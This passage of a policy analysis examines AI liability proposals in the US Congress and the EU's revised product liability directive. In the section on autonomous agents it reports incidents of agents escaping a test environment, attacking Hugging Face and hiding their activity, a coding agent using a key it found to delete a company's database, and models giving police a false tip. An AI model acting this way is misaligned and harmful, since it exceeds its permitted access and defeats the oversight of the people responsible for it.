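The bill covers more kinds of harm than ordinary negligence law, including financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress. The victims of online scams in one of Weil's near misses could therefore sue, which Ramakrishnan thinks they usually can't do for negligence now. But they would recover only their own losses. The bill allows damages and restitution but doesn't mention punitive damages. Only the US Attorney General could seek civil penalties, and the bill gives no amount or formula for them. A court would have no instruction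 to charge the developer for the larger disaster it had risked.

### When the developer can't pay

The bill calls a company that uses or operates an AI system a deployer. A deployer would normally be liable only if it had substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. A court would have to dismiss an innocent deployer on request, provided the developer was also a defendant and could pay any likely judgment.

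If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer could be liable for everything the developer would have owed. For example, a bank might run its customer service on a start-up's model. If the model defrauded thousands of people and the start-up went bankrupt, the victims could collect from the bank, which could then try to recover the money from the start-up.

This is the closest the AI LEAD Act comes to solving the judgment-proof problem. It gives large customers a reason to ask whether their supplier has insurance, though it doesn't require any. It would have helped little against Character Technologies, which ran its own app and so was both developer and deployer. It also wouldn't provide $1 trillion after a catastrophe, since few customers could pay more than a small part of that.

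The rule may also reach too many people. The definition of a deployer includes anyone who uses an AI system for "personal or commercial use", so on a literal reading, a person with a chatbot subscription could be held liable in place of the chatbot's bankrupt developer. A court would presumably avoid that result, but careful drafting would rule it out in the text.

Developers and deployers could not use their terms and conditions to waive anyone's rights or unreasonably limit their liability. Before offering a system in the United States, foreign developers would have to name an agent there to receive legal papers. That would make them easier to sue, but it might not make it easier to collect damages from them.

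The bill would preempt state law only where the two conflict, and states could adopt stronger protections. Rhode Island could probably still impose strict liability without proof of a defect, but a liability shield like the one Illinois considered would probably conflict with the federal right to sue. The bill does not mention Section 230, so a developer could still argue that its immunity bars a claim about what the developer's chatbot wrote.

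PolicySoup listed the AI LEAD Act as being in the Senate Judiciary Committee in June 2026, and PolicyRisk still listed it as introduced at the end of August.

### Immunity in exchange for disclosure

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, instead proposed limiting developers' liability in June 2025. The *RISE Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would make a developer immune from civil liability for an AI system's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, used the system to serve a client.

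In return, the developer would have to publish a model card describing the system's training data, tests and limitations, and a model specification containing the instructions that shape its behaviour. The specification would include hidden prompts and the guidance for people who rate the model's answers. The developer could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. It would also have to give professionals clear documentation of known failures.

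The immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. A developer could also lose it by failing to update its documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new failure, if that omission caused harm. Like other rules that depend on what a developer knows, this one gives developers some reason not to search thoroughly for failures.

Sen. Cynthia Lummis said the bill "doesn't create blanket immunity for AI" and that professionals would remain responsible for their advice, according to her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025). This arrangement is reasonable when a lawyer can check a citation before filing it, but much less reasonable when an error could hurt people who never hired the professional.

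Suppose an engineer uses an AI system to inspect a dam for its owner. The system misses a crack, and the dam fails and floods a town. The immunity covers errors in professional work even when they injure people other than the client, so the residents could not sue the developer if it had only been careless. They could sue the engineer, who could not pay for all the damage. But most of the catastrophes that worry AI scholars don't involve a professional serving a client, and the bill would not change existing liability for those.

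PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* listed the bill in the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2026. The bill's intended effective date, 1 December 2025, had already passed.

### Drafts from 2026

Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft released by March 2026, would require AI developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm. It would also change Section 230 and override some state AI laws while letting states adopt stronger protections, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The law firm thinks the draft might leave much state consumer protection law in place, although the draft's stated aim is a single federal rulebook.

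That autumn, members of Congress turned to AI agents. A Hawley bill addresses hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would help third parties sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

### Speech, innovation and the cost of lawsuits

The American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Americans for Prosperity and the Chamber of Progress, which seldom agree, signed a letter warning that the 2023 bill would threaten free expression, content moderation and innovation, according to Akin's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023). Their concern about moderation is well founded, because the bill could remove immunity for posts in which an AI tool played only a small part. Blumenthal answered that AI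 companies should take responsibility for their own business decisions. That is a good argument for holding companies liable for what their chatbots write, but it doesn't justify the bill's breadth.

Durbin and Hawley tried to avoid the First Amendment problem by stating in the AI LEAD Act's findings that it sets rules for products "without implicating expressive speech", but Congress can't settle a constitutional question with a finding. A developer sued over what its model wrote would still raise a First Amendment defense, as Character Technologies did.

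The R Street Institute's *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated* warned that the 2023 bill could stop "the next digital revolution before it starts". Generative AI has since grown enormously without any court clearly extending Section 230 immunity to it, which makes the prediction look exaggerated. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, published by Sen. Josh Hawley's office, Durbin told AI companies to "keep innovating, but do it responsibly". His remark doesn't answer Ramakrishnan's narrower point that strict liability can make developers withdraw capabilities whose benefits go mostly to other people.

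The complaint about litigation costs is harder to dismiss. Section 230 is valuable to companies largely because it can end a case before they have to hand over documents and question witnesses. In August 2026 a federal appeals court held that Meta could not immediately appeal a ruling denying it Section 230 immunity. Cope (2026) argues in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that services of every size will now face longer and costlier lawsuits. Removing the immunity altogether would add to those costs, even for companies that eventually won, as Meta did in *Bouck*.

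The AI LEAD Act would also allow claims for distress and damaged reputation and let courts award legal fees. Its sponsors argue in the bill's findings that a federal standard would make liability more predictable. But states could still impose stricter rules, so a national company would have to satisfy both. The bill would apply to harm that happened before Congress passed it, and Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* questions whether that would be fair. Retroactive liability may compensate victims, but it can't deter conduct that has already happened.

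Jess Miers, a law professor, thinks generative AI will eventually need a new immunity tailored to it. Miers told Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) that it is hard to justify liability when a company has installed reasonable safeguards and a user deliberately gets around them. Under negligence, such a company should already win, but an immunity might let it win sooner. However, a judge would often need evidence to decide whether the safeguards were reasonable, and gathering that evidence makes lawsuits expensive.

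### Where the bills came from

Weil's main paper came too late to be a source for the 2023 bill, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced that June, a month after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified at a hearing. Weil only began the PIBBSS fellowship that summer, and the article by van der Merwe and colleagues came out in May 2024.

The AI LEAD Act is much more clearly connected to children's safety campaigns. Its findings mention teenagers who died after a chatbot "exploited" them but do not mention pandemics or power grids, and the sponsors give the same reason for acting in their summary. The US Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* quotes supporters including Fairplay, which campaigns to protect children from harmful technology and marketing.

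*Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a commentary by the law firm Leake Andersson, traces the bill partly to a model product liability law from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that writes bills for state legislators. That would explain why the bill follows ordinary product liability so closely. Trial lawyers would benefit from the fee awards and the ban on waivers, so they have a motive to support the bill, but this doesn't show that they helped write it.

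None of the three bills includes strict liability without a defect, damages for uninsurable risk, or compulsory insurance, which are the distinctive parts of Weil's proposal. One of the funded scholars might still have advised a senator's staff in private. The RISE Act's findings mention superintelligence and the future of human civilisation, so at least one sponsor had encountered concerns about advanced AI, but Lummis responded by proposing disclosure and a liability shield for developers.

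## The federal argument over liability for autonomous AI agents

The earlier liability bills in Congress were mostly a response to chatbots and their users. In the summer and autumn of 2026, AI companies disclosed that their own AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, had broken into other organisations' computers. Members of Congress began to ask who should pay for such attacks. The question mattered more because the Trump administration was presenting liability as the alternative to new safety rules.

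### Who was harmed, and who might be liable

In the best-known incident, about 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They tried to steal data and hide their activity, according to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). This is apparently the July escape that Ramakrishnan describes. OpenAI would be the obvious defendant because it both built and ran the agents. It could not blame a customer's carelessness, and Hugging Face was a bystander.

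Responsibility is harder to assign in the case of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. In April, a coding agent there ran into a problem with its credentials, found a key to the company's cloud storage in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the volume that held the main database (Brinsa 2026, *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*). Cursor made the agent, Anthropic made the model it ran on, and PocketOS had presumably left the key where the agent could find it. Each of the three could blame the other two. If the rental businesses lost bookings, they would have suffered a purely financial loss, which negligence law seldom compensates.

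In other incidents, a criminal uses the model. Kurt Gaudette of the security company Dragos told a Senate hearing on 30 September about a model that guided an attacker into a water utility's control network. In such a case, the developer would blame the attacker, whom the utility may never find.

### The administration's preference for existing law

In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators "liable for what they build and generate" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. Trump has also said that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand, according to Eastland (2026, *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models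 Gone Rogue*).

This resembles Weil's position, but Weil wants legislatures to change liability law because he thinks the existing rules let developers avoid paying for much of the harm they risk. An earlier federal policy framework also took a narrower view of developers' responsibility. According to The Fulcrum's summary, under the framework developers should not be responsible when someone else misuses their tools, and Congress should avoid open-ended liability. That is compatible with Bessent's remark if he meant only agents that act on their own.

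Existing law is a reasonable place to start for incidents like the Hugging Face attack, because the victim knows who attacked it and OpenAI can afford to pay for the damage. After a catastrophe, victims are unlikely to know who caused the harm, and whoever caused it is unlikely to be able to pay.

On 9 October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force warned developers that they must disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. Stanciuc notes that the warning came after Anthropic revealed that its models had given police a false tip during a test. The warning threatened consequences, which Eastland describes as unspecified, and its legal basis was also unclear. Nine days earlier, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, had told senators that the law does not require AI companies to report when someone hacks or exploits their frontier models. California's SB 53 does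 require reports of serious safety incidents, so his point applies mainly to federal law.

The administration soon stopped relying on liability alone. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that by early December the Super Intelligence Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. They describe the administration's current approach as, in effect, approval before release. If that is right, the government has adopted a form of ex ante regulation without waiting for Congress.

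### Laws written for human wrongdoers

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent. Ohm told the senators that this standard was written for human perpetrators. A person who knowingly sends police a fake tip may commit a crime, but prosecutors can't charge a model, and they would struggle to charge its developer if nobody there intended the tip. Stanciuc reports that Weil, who now teaches at the University of Houston, thinks the gap is wider and that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, without anyone being liable.

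Ohm was more hopeful about civil law. He said at the hearing that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive practices could already hold developers to account, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Brinsa notes that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the commission, has refused to treat AI agents as independent actors. But only the commission can enforce its statute, so injured people cannot sue under it.

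Ohm and Weil are probably both right about different cases. A hospital has an ordinary negligence claim if a careless developer's agent destroys its equipment, but if the developer was careful and its agent still drains a stranger's bank account, the stranger may have no claim against anyone. Donald Hawthorne, a practising lawyer, raises the same difficulty in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, writing that negligence may not be an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties.

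Deborah DeMott, who drafted the American Law Institute's Restatement on agency, considers an AI agent a tool that a developer makes and a user deploys, not the legal agent of either, according to Mik (2026) in *A Warning on Agentic AI*. Under this view, a company could not treat its software as a separate wrongdoer. A victim also could not hold a careful company vicariously liable for what its software did, and would have to prove negligence or a product defect, or rely on a new strict liability rule.

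### The three proposals

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, responded with the AI Agent Accountability Act. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, followed with a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. The SAFE AI Act, a broader draft from the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, also has a liability clause.

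| | AI Agent Accountability Act | CLAIM Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Hacking by AI agents | Harm that agents do to third parties | Models' unintended actions against third parties |
| Standard for developers | Failure to use reasonable safeguards, if they knew or should have known the agent could hack | Strict liability | Apparently strict liability |
| Liability of users | Yes, for reckless use | None reported | None reported |
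| Who could bring a case | Federal and state attorneys general, and probably victims | Injured third parties | Presumably injured third parties |
| Remedies | Civil liability and criminal penalties | Damages | Not reported |
| Insurance duty | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Status | Announced 1 October 2026 | Discussion draft, 7 October 2026 | Discussion draft, as of 4 December 2026 |

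### Hawley and Murphy: prison as well as damages

The Hawley and Murphy bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. At the hearing, Hawley said that AI agents are products and that their makers should be responsible if they build them recklessly. This fits the AI LEAD Act, his earlier product liability bill. But the developer standard that 葉 describes is lower than recklessness and close to negligence. A developer would be liable if it failed to use reasonable safeguards against hacking and should have known what its agent could do.

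Under the "should have known" standard, a developer that never tested its agent's hacking skills could not use its ignorance as a defense. This addresses Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages developers from looking for dangers.

Murphy said that executives could go to prison. The threat of prison would partly address the judgment-proof problem, because it can deter executives whose company could never pay for the damage. But prosecutors would have to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, and American criminal law rarely punishes carelessness alone, so judges might read the criminal part of the bill narrowly.

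The civil part may have a drafting problem. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act already lets hacking victims sue for compensation, but it bars suits over the negligent design of software. A developer could argue that weak safeguards are negligent design. Unless the senators change the clause, victims might be able to sue the user of an agent but not its maker. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm suggested Congress add a right for consumers to sue both developers and deployers.

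Graham reports that the senators have introduced the bill, but Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, said only that they had announced it, so its status is slightly uncertain.

### Trahan's CLAIM Act

Trahan's draft goes further on civil liability. Stanciuc reports that it would make developers responsible for harm by their agents even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu describes its aim as making it easier for third parties to sue. Its reported standard matches the strict liability part of Weil's scheme more clearly than those of the other two proposals do.

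The CLAIM Act is also broader than the Hawley and Murphy bill, which covers only hacking. The AI system in Weil's clinical-trial example does not hack anything, so that bill would not help the volunteers, but the CLAIM Act might.

Ohm also favours strict liability but, as LaCasse reports it, only for deaths and serious physical injuries linked to an AI-related cyber incident. That limit would exclude Hugging Face, whose losses involved data. Keeping the strictest rule for the worst harms is sensible if the main worry about strict liability is that developers will withdraw useful everyday features. But it would also exclude most near misses that do only financial damage, the cases in which Weil most wants lawsuits.

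### The SAFE AI Act's liability clause

Hashim and colleagues describe the SAFE AI Act's liability regime as ambitious and say it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. In their summary, they don't specify whose intention counts. If a user tells an agent to raise money and it robs a stranger, neither the user nor the developer intended the robbery, so the clause should apply. If the user tells the agent to rob the stranger, the user intended the robbery but the developer did not. A rule based on the developer's intention would therefore make the developer liable for most misuse, which Ball and the earlier federal framework both oppose.

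Most of the draft is regulation. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before any internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Liability would therefore supplement safety rules, an arrangement that Shavell found is usually best. But apart from emergency orders to halt a model, most of the measures would take 18 months to start.

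### The Hugging Face attack under each proposal

Suppose the attack cost Hugging Face $20 million (an invented figure) and OpenAI's containment was as good as any competitor's. OpenAI would probably owe nothing under the Hawley and Murphy bill, because it could argue that its safeguards were reasonable. It would owe the full $20 million under the CLAIM Act, and probably under the SAFE AI Act too, provided that act's liability clause covers a model that escapes during testing.

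The attack also resembles the near misses in Weil's proposal, because the agents escaped, tried to hide what they had done, and caused limited harm before people discovered them. If a jury found that running the test had carried a 0.01% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, Weil would add $100 million in punitive damages. None of the three proposals is known to include such damages, so under them OpenAI would pay at most a sixth of what Weil thinks it should.

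### Would ordinary tort claims survive?

Congress could also reduce developers' liability by preempting state law, which includes most tort law. In June, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released a draft bill, the Great American AI Act. It would have stopped states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, large developers would have had to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and submit to audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The sponsors argued that the risks of AI cross state lines, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

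Ordinary negligence claims would probably have survived, because negligence law applies to everyone and does not target AI. The Supreme Court took a similar view of a differently worded statute in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002). Congress had barred certain state boat safety laws and regulations, but the Court still let a family sue over an engine without a propeller guard. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), by contrast, the Court blocked a suit over a heart catheter because a federal statute overrode state "requirements", which the Court read to include tort duties.

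The strict liability bills in Rhode Island and New York would have been more vulnerable, since they single out AI developers. The outcome would be harder to predict if a state judge declared frontier training abnormally dangerous, because the ruling would be both ordinary common law and a rule aimed at AI development.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would create a federal duty of care, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The senators had not published any text by mid-September. If the bill displaced tort claims and only the government could enforce the new duty, victims would have less protection than they have now.

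Government approval of AI models could weaken tort claims even if the bill creating it did not mention tort law. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver sued because her car had no airbag. The Supreme Court held that her suit conflicted with federal rules, which deliberately let carmakers choose among several safety devices, even though the statute preserved common law liability. A developer whose model had passed a federal review could similarly argue that a jury should not find the release negligent. Congress could reduce this risk by stating clearly that approval means only that a model meets a minimum standard.

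Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), it would let the government act against advanced models only over imminent, catastrophic risks. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that it is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, another Obernolte and Trahan bill, and might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop. This criticism concerns regulators' powers. As with the House and Senate drafts, the effect on tort claims would depend on whether the bill overrides general state law and whether compliance protects a developer in court.

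Support for preemption had fallen by December. Hashim and colleagues point out that the SAFE AI Act, Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would not override stronger state laws. That leaves room for state tort law, although a developer could still argue that a state tort claim conflicts with federal law, as in *Geier*. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, so the bill may have lost Republican support by dropping preemption.

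### Objections from Republicans and industry

Hawley's Republican colleagues mostly worried about China. Senator Joni Ernst said the United States must keep innovating and not fall behind, and Senator Rick Scott said much the same. Competition with China is a weak objection to the Hawley and Murphy bill, which would require little of a developer that already uses reasonable safeguards. The objection is stronger against strict liability. If criminals attacked an American hospital with a free Chinese model, the hospital would probably never collect damages from the model's developer, so American companies would bear most of the cost of strict liability.

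More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open models, which they say strengthen defences and increase transparency. Strict liability would still allow open models, but a small developer might decide not to release one because it couldn't recall it afterwards.

OpenAI did not take a clear position on liability at the hearing. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined Hawley's invitation, and a spokesperson said the company wanted to work with Congress on legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". Hawley complained that AI executives admit their products are out of control but deny responsibility for them, and he objected to their request for an antitrust exemption.

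Advocates of stricter rules prioritized other measures over liability. In a September letter published by ARI (2026), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode AI, the Future of Life Institute and other groups asked Senate leaders for binding federal standards, independent audits and no preemption of stronger state laws. They did not ask for strict liability or compulsory insurance.

### The scholars' part

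Weil's role in the autumn debate was mostly public. He commented in the press, and on 30 October, more than three weeks after Trahan released her draft CLAIM Act, he proposed three changes to liability law in an article. The draft's strict liability rule resembles his proposal, but the resemblance alone doesn't show that he influenced it. The idea is much older than his work, and Ohm had recommended strict liability to the Senate a week before the draft's release.

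Ohm was the only law professor among the five witnesses on 30 September, who included Chris Painter of METR and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research. Weil had once suggested that METR and Apollo Research could help juries estimate catastrophic risk, but Hobbhahn's main recommendation was a regulatory one, that independent researchers should have employee-level access to test models throughout development. The SAFE AI Act would similarly put government evaluators inside AI companies.

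## The European Union's two liability directives

While Congress debates its drafts, the European Union has passed a law that will make AI developers strictly liable for some of the harm their systems cause. It covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed it in September 2022 together with the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped victims prove negligence. The Commission withdrew that second proposal in 2025.

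A directive does not bind companies directly. It sets out what national laws must achieve, and each member state then writes its own.

### How the withdrawn directive would have worked

The European Commission's failed proposal, *Adapting non-contractual civil liability rules to artificial intelligence (AI Liability Directive)* (2022), would have left each country's negligence law in place but made negligence easier to prove. A victim with a plausible claim could have asked a court to order disclosure of evidence about a high-risk AI system. If the defendant refused to comply, the court would have presumed that the defendant had breached its duty of care, though the defendant could have rebutted this presumption (EU Law Analysis, 2023).

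The proposal would also have made causation easier to prove. The European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022) gives the example of a delivery company that ignores the instructions for its drones, one of which hits a pedestrian. The pedestrian would have to show that the company broke the instructions and that this probably affected how the drone's AI behaved. The court could then presume that the breach caused the accident, unless the company proved another cause, such as a sudden gust of wind.

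These rules would have helped people harmed by a frontier model less. Under the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on its purpose, such as hiring or medical diagnosis. A general-purpose model that criminals used for hacking would not obviously count as high-risk, so its developer might not have had to disclose anything. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption of causation would have applied only if the court found causation excessively difficult to prove.

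Victims would also still have had to prove fault, a requirement that the European consumer federation BEUC criticised in 2022. The European Parliament had asked for strict liability in 2020, with compulsory insurance for high-risk systems. But it wanted to cap liability for deaths and injuries at €2 million, which would be very little after a catastrophe. In a July 2025 study for the Parliament's legal affairs committee, Andrea Bertolini also recommended strict liability for high-risk AI, with a single operator liable to victims.

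### Why the Commission gave up

By then the Commission had announced that it would withdraw the proposal. Commissioner Jozef Síkela told the Parliament in October 2026 that the Commission had supported the directive but that there was "big reluctance" in the Council, where national governments vote on EU laws (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. Both explanations are probably true, since a proposal that governments dislike is easy to drop. Technology trade groups had also argued that the new product liability law made a second directive unnecessary.

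The agent attacks of 2026 revived the argument. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a liability act that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swede from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. Stanciuc reports that even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

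Kokalari's reply doesn't help injured people because, as the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei points out, fines under the AI Act can punish a company without compensating its victims. Síkela's better answer was that the revised product liability law covers some of the same ground.

### What makes an AI system defective

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a law from 1985. It treats AI developers as manufacturers and software as a product, whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud. This settles for the EU whether software is a product, a question that divides American courts. Ball was wrong to write in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that Europe's software liability rules don't apply to any AI systems. He seems to have had the withdrawn directive in mind.

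A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public is entitled to expect. A court considers how people can be expected to use the product, whether it can learn after release, and whether it meets cybersecurity requirements. A developer can't escape liability by listing every possible danger in a warning. A developer that designs a system capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. Unlike many American plaintiffs, the victim does not have to identify a safer alternative design.

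The development risk defence lets developers avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available. It would not help a developer that knows its models sometimes deceive people but doesn't know how to stop them, because that defect has been discovered. Negligence law might excuse the same developer, which worries Weil. A European court could still decide that the public isn't entitled to expect a general-purpose model to be free of such behaviour.

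The defence also depends on what experts could have known, not on what the developer knew, so a company gains little by avoiding tests that others have already run. The outcome is less clear if nobody has run them, and Ramakrishnan worries that most of the people able to run them work for the developers.

### Updates, evidence and presumptions

Makers of ordinary products can usually escape liability for defects that arise after sale, but a software developer can't as long as it is able to update the product. It is liable for a bad update and for failing to supply a security update that the product needed to stay safe. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can always update it. Claims normally expire ten years after the product reaches the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

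Victims must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this considerably easier. Once a claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence in a form that people can understand. The court must presume a defect if the developer refuses, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use (the directive's example is a glass bottle that explodes).

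If the case is still too complex to prove, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely, without explaining the inner workings of the AI system. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

The malfunction rule goes further than Ramakrishnan's similar proposal for American negligence law. His rule would let a jury infer carelessness, whereas a European judge must presume a defect, regardless of whether anyone was careless.

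### Models that never reach the market

The directive exempts free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in the software, but the developer is not. Supplying software for free can still be commercial, for example if users provide personal data in exchange. A company that publishes a model's weights to attract customers might therefore be liable, although no court has decided such a case.

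A developer is also exempt if it proves that it neither placed the product on the European market nor put it into service there. Putting a product into service means using it commercially in the EU for the first time, so a company that uses its own model in-house in Paris might not be exempt. A developer whose model escaped from a test in California, or was stolen before release, probably would be. Van Sparrentak's call for a law on testing and development addresses this gap.

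### Which countries have changed their laws

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the rules. Many will be late.

| Progress | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law passed | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law by late summer 2026 | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps by late summer 2026 | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
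| No public progress by late summer 2026 | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Most of the table comes from Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), and some countries' status may have changed since. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria later consulted on a draft, but the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). In a country that misses the deadline, courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they generally can't apply the directive itself against a private company.

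Member states may not make the rules stricter or more lenient except where the directive allows it. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues report in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025) that Finland's draft excludes the development risk defence, while Germany and at least eight other countries keep it. Reed Smith says the Finnish and Swedish drafts may let victims in complex cases benefit more easily from the presumptions, which the directive may not permit.

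Models already on the market stay under the 1985 rules until their developers substantially modify them. This gap in the new directive's coverage should close quickly, because frontier developers release new models every few months.

### An attack on a hospital network

Suppose that in 2027 criminals use an AI agent to disable a German hospital's network. The agent runs on a frontier model that its developer sells as a cloud service. Scanners and patient records are unavailable for a week. Delayed treatment leaves twenty patients with lasting injuries and losses averaging €400,000 each, and the hospital loses €50 million.

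| Who was harmed | Loss | Covered, if the model was defective? |
|---|---|---|
| Injured patients | Treatment, lost income, pain and suffering | Yes, with pain and suffering subject to national law |
| A patient's health insurer | Treatment it paid for | Yes, if it has taken over the patient's claim |
| A doctor whose own laptop the attack ruined | The laptop, which the doctor also used at home | Yes |
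| The same doctor | Work files on the laptop | No |
| Patients whose records leaked | Loss of privacy | No, though data protection law may help |
| A self-employed nurse | A week's lost pay | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| The hospital | Equipment and revenue | No, because only natural persons can claim for their own losses |

If every patient won, the developer would owe them €8 million, less than a seventh of the €58 million that they and the hospital lost. The directive would therefore give the developer a fairly weak incentive to prevent attacks that mostly damage businesses. Victims of a purely financial scam would get nothing under it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise says that companies that sell AI agents will be liable without fault for injuries but not for lost money.

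The patients' claims could also fail, mainly because a defect would be hard to prove when the model did what its users asked. The European test is more favourable to the patients than the one in the American fertiliser case, because it depends on what the public expects rather than what the product's users expect. The public might reasonably expect a model to refuse to attack hospitals. But the patients probably couldn't rely on the malfunction presumption, because the directive defines foreseeable use in terms of lawful behaviour.

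They might instead argue that the developer broke a mandatory safety rule. In Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute explains that the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and that the Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. No court has decided whether these duties count as product safety rules for this purpose.

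If the patients proved a defect, the developer could not reduce what it owed by blaming the criminals. It could still argue that the criminals would have succeeded with another tool. If the model had only written instructions that the criminals followed, the developer could argue that information is not a product. The patients would first have to find out which model the criminals used, because the disclosure rules help only once they have someone to sue.

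The patients might do better to sue the company that made the hospital's network software. If the criminals got in through a flaw the company had failed to fix, the case would closely match the directive's example of an attacker exploiting a vulnerability.

The hospital would have to sue under ordinary German law, probably for negligence. The withdrawn directive was meant for claims like this, because it covered businesses as well as individuals. It might have helped the hospital prove causation, but it probably would not have helped it obtain the developer's records unless the model counted as high-risk.

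### No insurance duty and no charge for near misses

The directive provides only for compensation, not for punitive damages, which most European legal systems reject. In Weil's clinical-trial example, the developer would pay for the volunteers' injuries but not for the catastrophic risk that the system revealed.

Developers don't have to carry insurance. The Commission only has to report on whether product liability insurance is available, first in 2030 and then every five years. If a developer goes bankrupt, member states may compensate its victims through a national scheme, but they don't have to set one up.

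The directive is tougher than several American proposals in other respects. It forbids caps on a manufacturer's liability, such as Germany's former limit of €85 million for injuries from the same defect, so Trout's capped scheme would conflict with it. It also forbids contracts that limit what a victim can claim. If the developer is outside the EU, victims can also sue its importer or authorised representative in Europe. That partly answers the worry that nobody could collect damages from a Chinese developer, although a free model downloaded from abroad may have no importer.

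A member state could probably still go further, because the directive preserves national liability on grounds other than a defect. Germany, for example, might be able to make frontier developers strictly liable for a dangerous activity, much as Weil proposes for American courts.

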